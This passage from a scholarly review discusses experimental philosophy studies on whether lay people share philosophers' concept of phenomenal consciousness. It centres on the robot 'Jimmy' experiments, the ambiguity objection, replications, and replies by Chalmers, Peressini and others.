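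This outcome slightly favours Sytsma, because Fiala, Arico and Nichols keep their model but have to give up the claim that reflection turns most people against attributing any mental state to a robot. They could still claim that reflection makes people somewhat more reluctant to attribute mental states of every kind to robots. The gap between robot and human in the first study is what we would expect if that were true, but it doesn't show that reflection was the cause.

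Sytsma thinks the two views even support each other. If the agency model is right, the low road disposes people to attribute all sorts of mental states, whether or not philosophers would call those states phenomenally conscious. He takes this as a sign that low-road processing does not make the distinction between phenomenally conscious states and other mental states obvious, and he takes his own work with Machery as a sign that high-road processing does not either.

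The low-road half of this adds little. The process that Fiala, Arico and Nichols describe responds to the faces and movements of other things, and people's own experience plays no part in it. It would therefore lead people to attribute mental states just as freely if everyone found phenomenal consciousness obvious in their own case.

Combining the two views also creates a problem. Suppose Jimmy's behaviour disposes people to think it both sees and feels pain, but on reflection they remember that robots can't feel pain. They remember no such thing about seeing, so they let that judgement stand. This would fully explain the 2010 result by what people have heard about robots, not by how they classify mental states. By limiting the platitude to pain and emotion, Sytsma protects the result from one objection but makes it easier to explain away.

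Sytsma could respond that the platitude needs explaining. If everyone recognised a single property that pains share with glimpses of red, the popular belief should be that robots experience nothing at all, so it is odd that the belief covers only pain and emotion. This response is reasonable, but popular beliefs about robots may owe a good deal to fiction, where a robot has to see in order to do anything and its lack of feelings makes the story interesting.

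## The dispute since 2014

Since Sytsma's chapter appeared, most of the argument about the robot Jimmy has been about what lay people mean by "see". According to the ambiguity objection, lay people who say that Jimmy sees red mean only that it registers colour information. "Feeling pain" is much harder to interpret that way. Lay people could therefore have the concept of conscious experience that philosophers attribute to them and still answer as they did in 2010, that Jimmy saw red but didn't feel pain. Philosophers would answer differently because they have spent years using "seeing red" as a standard example of conscious experience.

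In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz attributes versions of this objection to Huebner, Peressini, Chalmers, and Fiala, Arico and Nichols. In his version, "seeing red" may be less likely than "feeling pain" to make people think of conscious experience, even if "see" doesn't have two dictionary senses. This is hard to rule out. Someone who reads about a robot sorting boxes has little reason to think about how the boxes look to the robot, whereas a story about electric shocks immediately brings the feeling to mind.

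Sytsma and Fischer describe an ambitious answer in *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*. The objection assumes that lay people distinguish between taking in information about red and being in a state with a felt quality. If they think that redness is a quality of the box, as the naive account holds, they have no felt quality of seeing to contrast with the information, so the ambiguity does not arise. But a person could think that the redness is in the box and still wonder whether the box looks like anything to Jimmy, just as someone who believes that heat is in the stove can still distinguish a thermometer detecting the heat from a person feeling a burn.

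### Peressini's experiencers

Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, thought that the question about the robot might be faulty, because asking whether a robot sees red or feels frustrated may make sense only to people who already think of robots as things that have experiences. He therefore distinguished phenomenally conscious mental states from phenomenally conscious subjects, which he called experiencers, and tested what people thought about both.

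His participants first had to learn the term from an explanation, which Wyrwa quotes. It says that human beings have an "inner life", and that there is something it is like to be each of us at any moment, made up of everything we are sensing, thinking and feeling. It contrasts us with thermostats, burglar alarms and bread machines, which monitor conditions and do the right thing at the right time, although there is nothing it is like to be one.

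Peressini concluded from the answers that experiments with "artificial experiencers" such as robots are a limited way to study the ordinary view of experience. He agreed with Sytsma and Machery that lay people do not share the philosophers' conception of subjective experience. But he also found that they have a conception of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and think of these qualities as physical.

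If Peressini is right about qualia, lay people recognise something close to what Sytsma thinks they miss. Wyrwa, citing Sytsma, objects that Peressini had just taught participants the concept, so the study measured how they used it, not how they thought about consciousness beforehand. Sytsma's reply, *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (2018), argues that Peressini's data do not undermine the 2010 conclusion. He and Machery had attacked the claim that phenomenal consciousness is obvious before any theory, and Peressini's participants had read a paragraph of theory.

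Peressini's defenders could answer that a few lines about thermostats can't teach anyone a difficult concept, so perhaps they only gave people a name for something they already knew. But people can overlook something that is easy to point out. Many had looked at the FedEx logo for years without noticing the white arrow between its last two letters, though most people see it as soon as someone mentions it.

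Díaz has evidence, independent of the dispute about robots, that people think of felt qualities as physical. He assumed that people can understand the concept of conscious experience and asked whether they find such experience puzzling. In his first study, 58 people read that scientists had linked pain to activity in one region of the brain, and read about water and H2O. Of these, 81% agreed that the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79% agreed that the feeling of pain just is that activity. On average, they accepted these statements about as readily as the matching ones about water.

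The story may have influenced participants' answers, so Díaz ran a second study with 64 people, some of whom read no story. Agreement about pain stayed almost the same (81% and 77%), although people now accepted the statements about water more readily than those about pain. These results count against the view that the hard problem is apparent to everyone. They give much weaker support to the negative hypothesis, because a person can find it obvious that pain feels like something and also believe, as many philosophers do, that the feeling is an event in the brain.

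### A rerun and a change of verb

Sytsma and Machery's result has held up when other researchers repeated the experiment. For *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, Cova, Strickland and colleagues had 20 teams in eight countries rerun 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. About 70% of the results replicated. An earlier project in psychology had led Cova and colleagues to think a figure near 35% was possible. The robot study was one of the 40, and Wyrwa reports that lay people were again more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red.

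The rerun makes it unlikely that the original difference was a fluke. But it can't resolve the ambiguity objection, because the new participants read the same words and could have taken them in the same loose sense.

Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, tested whether the results depended on the wording. Critics had suggested that "experience" was the ordinary term most likely to make people think of phenomenal consciousness. If so, people should be less willing to say that the robot Jimmy experienced red than that it saw red. In a cross-cultural study, Sytsma and Ozdemir kept the four original combinations of robot or human with red or pain, and added four with questions about "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain". With the new wording, lay people still tended to say that the robot experienced red and to deny that it experienced pain.

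Sytsma and Ozdemir were criticising an argument by Chalmers, who had proposed a "meta-problem" of consciousness, which is to explain why we think that consciousness poses a problem. They question who "we" refers to. If most people don't recognise phenomenal consciousness, they can't find it puzzling, and the task is to explain why some philosophers do. In *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses*, Ozdemir (2022) instead asks why anyone should believe in phenomenal consciousness when so few people have the intuitions that are supposed to support it.

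The new question answers the objection only if ordinary people use "experience" roughly as philosophers of mind do, and Sytsma has since found that they don't. He and Fischer collected about 600 uses of "experience" and "experiences" from ordinary American English, academic writing and philosophy journals, and sorted them by meaning. In the ordinary texts, only 3 of 98 uses of "experience" and 2 of 97 uses of "experiences" referred to something mental. All five came from semi-academic settings, such as an interview with a professor. Most of the other uses referred to what someone had learned or lived through, as in working "a couple years to get experience", or the days when college was "a pretty bare-bones experience". In articles on the philosophy of mind, 19 of 29 uses of the singular and 37 of 43 uses of the plural referred to something mental.

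This counts against philosophers who treat "experience" as the everyday word for phenomenal consciousness. It also weakens Sytsma and Ozdemir's reply to the ambiguity objection. If "experience" doesn't ordinarily refer to a felt state, people who say that Jimmy experienced red may mean only that it encountered something red, and the new question is no less ambiguous than the old one. But the study is mostly about nouns, and the question about Jimmy used a verb. The ordinary samples contained only 12 uses of that verb, three of them about mental states, which is too few to settle how people understand it.

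### Chalmers's reply

In *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?*, Chalmers (2020) says the result suggests that "experience red" and "see red" are "less different than I thought" (quoted in Sytsma and Fischer). He did not conclude that people lack a concept of phenomenal consciousness. He says most words in this area have several meanings, so people could have the concept even if no word is reserved for it.

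That is true, but it makes the claim about ordinary people difficult to test, because a defender can always say that a given question failed to bring out the right meaning. Sytsma and Fischer concede that studies like theirs cannot rule out that people have the concept, but say that people tend not to use it in the cases where philosophers would expect them to. If phenomenal consciousness is as central and manifest as Chalmers has said, it is strange that the concept is so hard to elicit.

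Wyrwa reports that Chalmers also replies that even if lay people have no single concept covering every phenomenally conscious state, they may have several narrower concepts for particular states. They might know how red looks and how pain feels without thinking of the two as examples of one thing, just as a child can know about dogs and goldfish before learning that both are vertebrates.

Sytsma and Machery's argument assumes that people to whom phenomenal consciousness was obvious would treat seeing red and feeling pain alike, but people who had only the narrower concepts would have no reason to do so. Whether the negative hypothesis survives depends on how one reads it. A child can be sure that there are dogs, and dogs are vertebrates, but it would be odd to say that the existence of vertebrates is obvious to the child. In the same way, each kind of experience could be obvious to people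 without the general property being obvious to them. Sytsma could accept that. Chalmers would have to give up the claim that everyone recognises the general property, but he could still hold that everyone is acquainted with instances of it.

The narrower concepts also don't explain the answers about Jimmy. People who have a concept of how red looks should doubt that a wheeled robot with a camera experiences red, just as they doubt that it feels pain. To explain why most people say yes, Chalmers has to add that the question did not make them think of how red looks. This addition is the ambiguity objection, so this part of his reply can't replace that objection.

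### How many kinds of state a test needs

Wyrwa thinks that researchers have not yet properly tested whether lay people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. In his view, a proper test would cover every kind of mental state that philosophers call phenomenally conscious, even thoughts and the sense of self, as well as states they regard as non-phenomenal, and would check whether lay people draw the line in the same place. He reviewed 16 papers published between 2008 and 2021, and none covered the whole range, even when he pooled all the experiments in a paper.

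One reason he gives for demanding so much is that seeing red and feeling pain have other things in common. Both happen without effort, carry information about physical things, and can matter for survival. If people treated the two alike, any of these similarities might explain it.

But people treated red and pain differently, and that matters for the chapter's purpose. Two novels by the same author at opposite ends of a room are enough to show that a friend doesn't arrange novels by author, while showing that the friend does would require checking many shelves. Sytsma's chapter makes a negative claim of this kind, and adding smells, moods and daydreams to the experiment would not remove that mismatch. Wyrwa's demand for a full range of states applies to Knobe and Prinz, who claimed that people have the concept, and to anyone who concludes from the robot studies that people have no such concept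 at all.

Another of Wyrwa's points does apply to the chapter. Sytsma and Machery assume that "seeing red" refers to a phenomenally conscious state for their participants, but how participants understand such phrases is part of what the experiment is supposed to discover. Philosophers disagree about whether perception is always conscious. Comparing people's judgments about seeing red and feeling pain is evidence about whether they have the concept of phenomenal consciousness only if both states are phenomenally conscious.

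Wyrwa wants researchers to describe experiences in everyday words that draw attention to how the experiences feel, without teaching anyone a new concept. He admits this is hard. A sentence about the joy of hearing a favourite song might direct people to what hearing it is like, or only to the tune and a tapping foot. Peressini gave participants too much instruction for their answers to show what they had noticed for themselves, though people who answered the 2010 question may have had too little guidance.

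### Whether people mean it literally

People who say "Jimmy sees red" may not believe that the robot really sees red. They may only be using a convenient way of speaking, as people do when they talk to their cars or say that a chess program wants the queen. Researchers who study how people interact with robots have recently taken up this possibility. Datteri (2025), in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, draws on the debate in philosophy of science about whether scientists must believe in the unobservable things their theories describe. He calls for research into whether people believe that the mental states they attribute to robots are real.

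Many writers hold that people can attribute such states without taking any view on whether they exist. In a 2024 preprint, Datteri argues that on a plausible reading of "attribute" and "ontological commitment", it is unclear how anyone could do this. His argument is conceptual, and he does not report an experiment on what people believe.

In a pilot study reported in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 people whether robots' mental states are real, both for today's robots and for robots in principle. People leaned more towards saying that the states were not real when asked about today's robots. Jimmy is simple even by today's standards, so this gives some support to those who suspect that people don't really mean it when they say that Jimmy sees.

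The support is limited because the study was about robot minds in general, not about seeing colours. Someone who thinks that seeing takes only a working camera and the right response might believe that Jimmy literally sees the box, even though no present-day robot has a mind in their view.

The dispute would not be settled even if everyone turned out to be speaking literally. A person can sincerely believe that Jimmy sees red and mean by this that Jimmy registers the colour. Datteri's argument, if it works, shows that people are not just pretending. But the ambiguity objection depends on people using "see" in an undemanding sense, which they can do without pretending.

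### Agency and inner workings

Fiala, Arico and Nichols's agency model has also gained defenders. Björnsson and Shepherd ran three studies to test whether changing people's beliefs about a machine's agency changes how conscious they think it is. They described a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human. Its inner workings were deterministic in one version, so that the same inputs always led to the same behaviour, and indeterministic in another. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the machine probably had a conscious mental life, which the statement described as consciously seeing colours, experiencing emotions and making decisions.

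The deterministic machine averaged 2.54 and the indeterministic one 4.17. When Björnsson and Shepherd removed decisions from the statement, in case they were affecting the result, the averages were 2.71 and 3.98. In the third study the averages were closer, at 3.08 and 3.71, but still significantly different. Telling people that scientists could or could not predict and control the machine made no significant difference to how conscious they thought it was. The third study also asked about free will, choice and moral knowledge, and a statistical analysis gave some evidence that determinism affected judgements of consciousness through ideas like these.

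Björnsson and Shepherd present their results as support for the agency model against Sytsma's criticism that it does not fit considered judgements. However, they did not vary any of the cues, such as eyes or movement, that are supposed to trigger the low-road disposition. Their machine behaved like a person in every version, and the versions differed only in a paragraph about causation that participants had to think about. The results are evidence that people connect consciousness with free choice when they reflect, which would add to the agency model without testing its claim about eyes and movement.

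The studies also can't show whether people treat colours and feelings alike, because participants gave a single rating to a statement that covered both. A machine that passes for human in almost everything it does averaged about 4 at best, while Jimmy, with its camera and wheels, had averaged above 5 for seeing red. People may have been more cautious because the statement included the words "consciously sees", as we would expect if the ambiguity objection is right. Or the mention of emotions in the same statement may have lowered the ratings, since people had been unwilling to attribute emotions to Jimmy as well.
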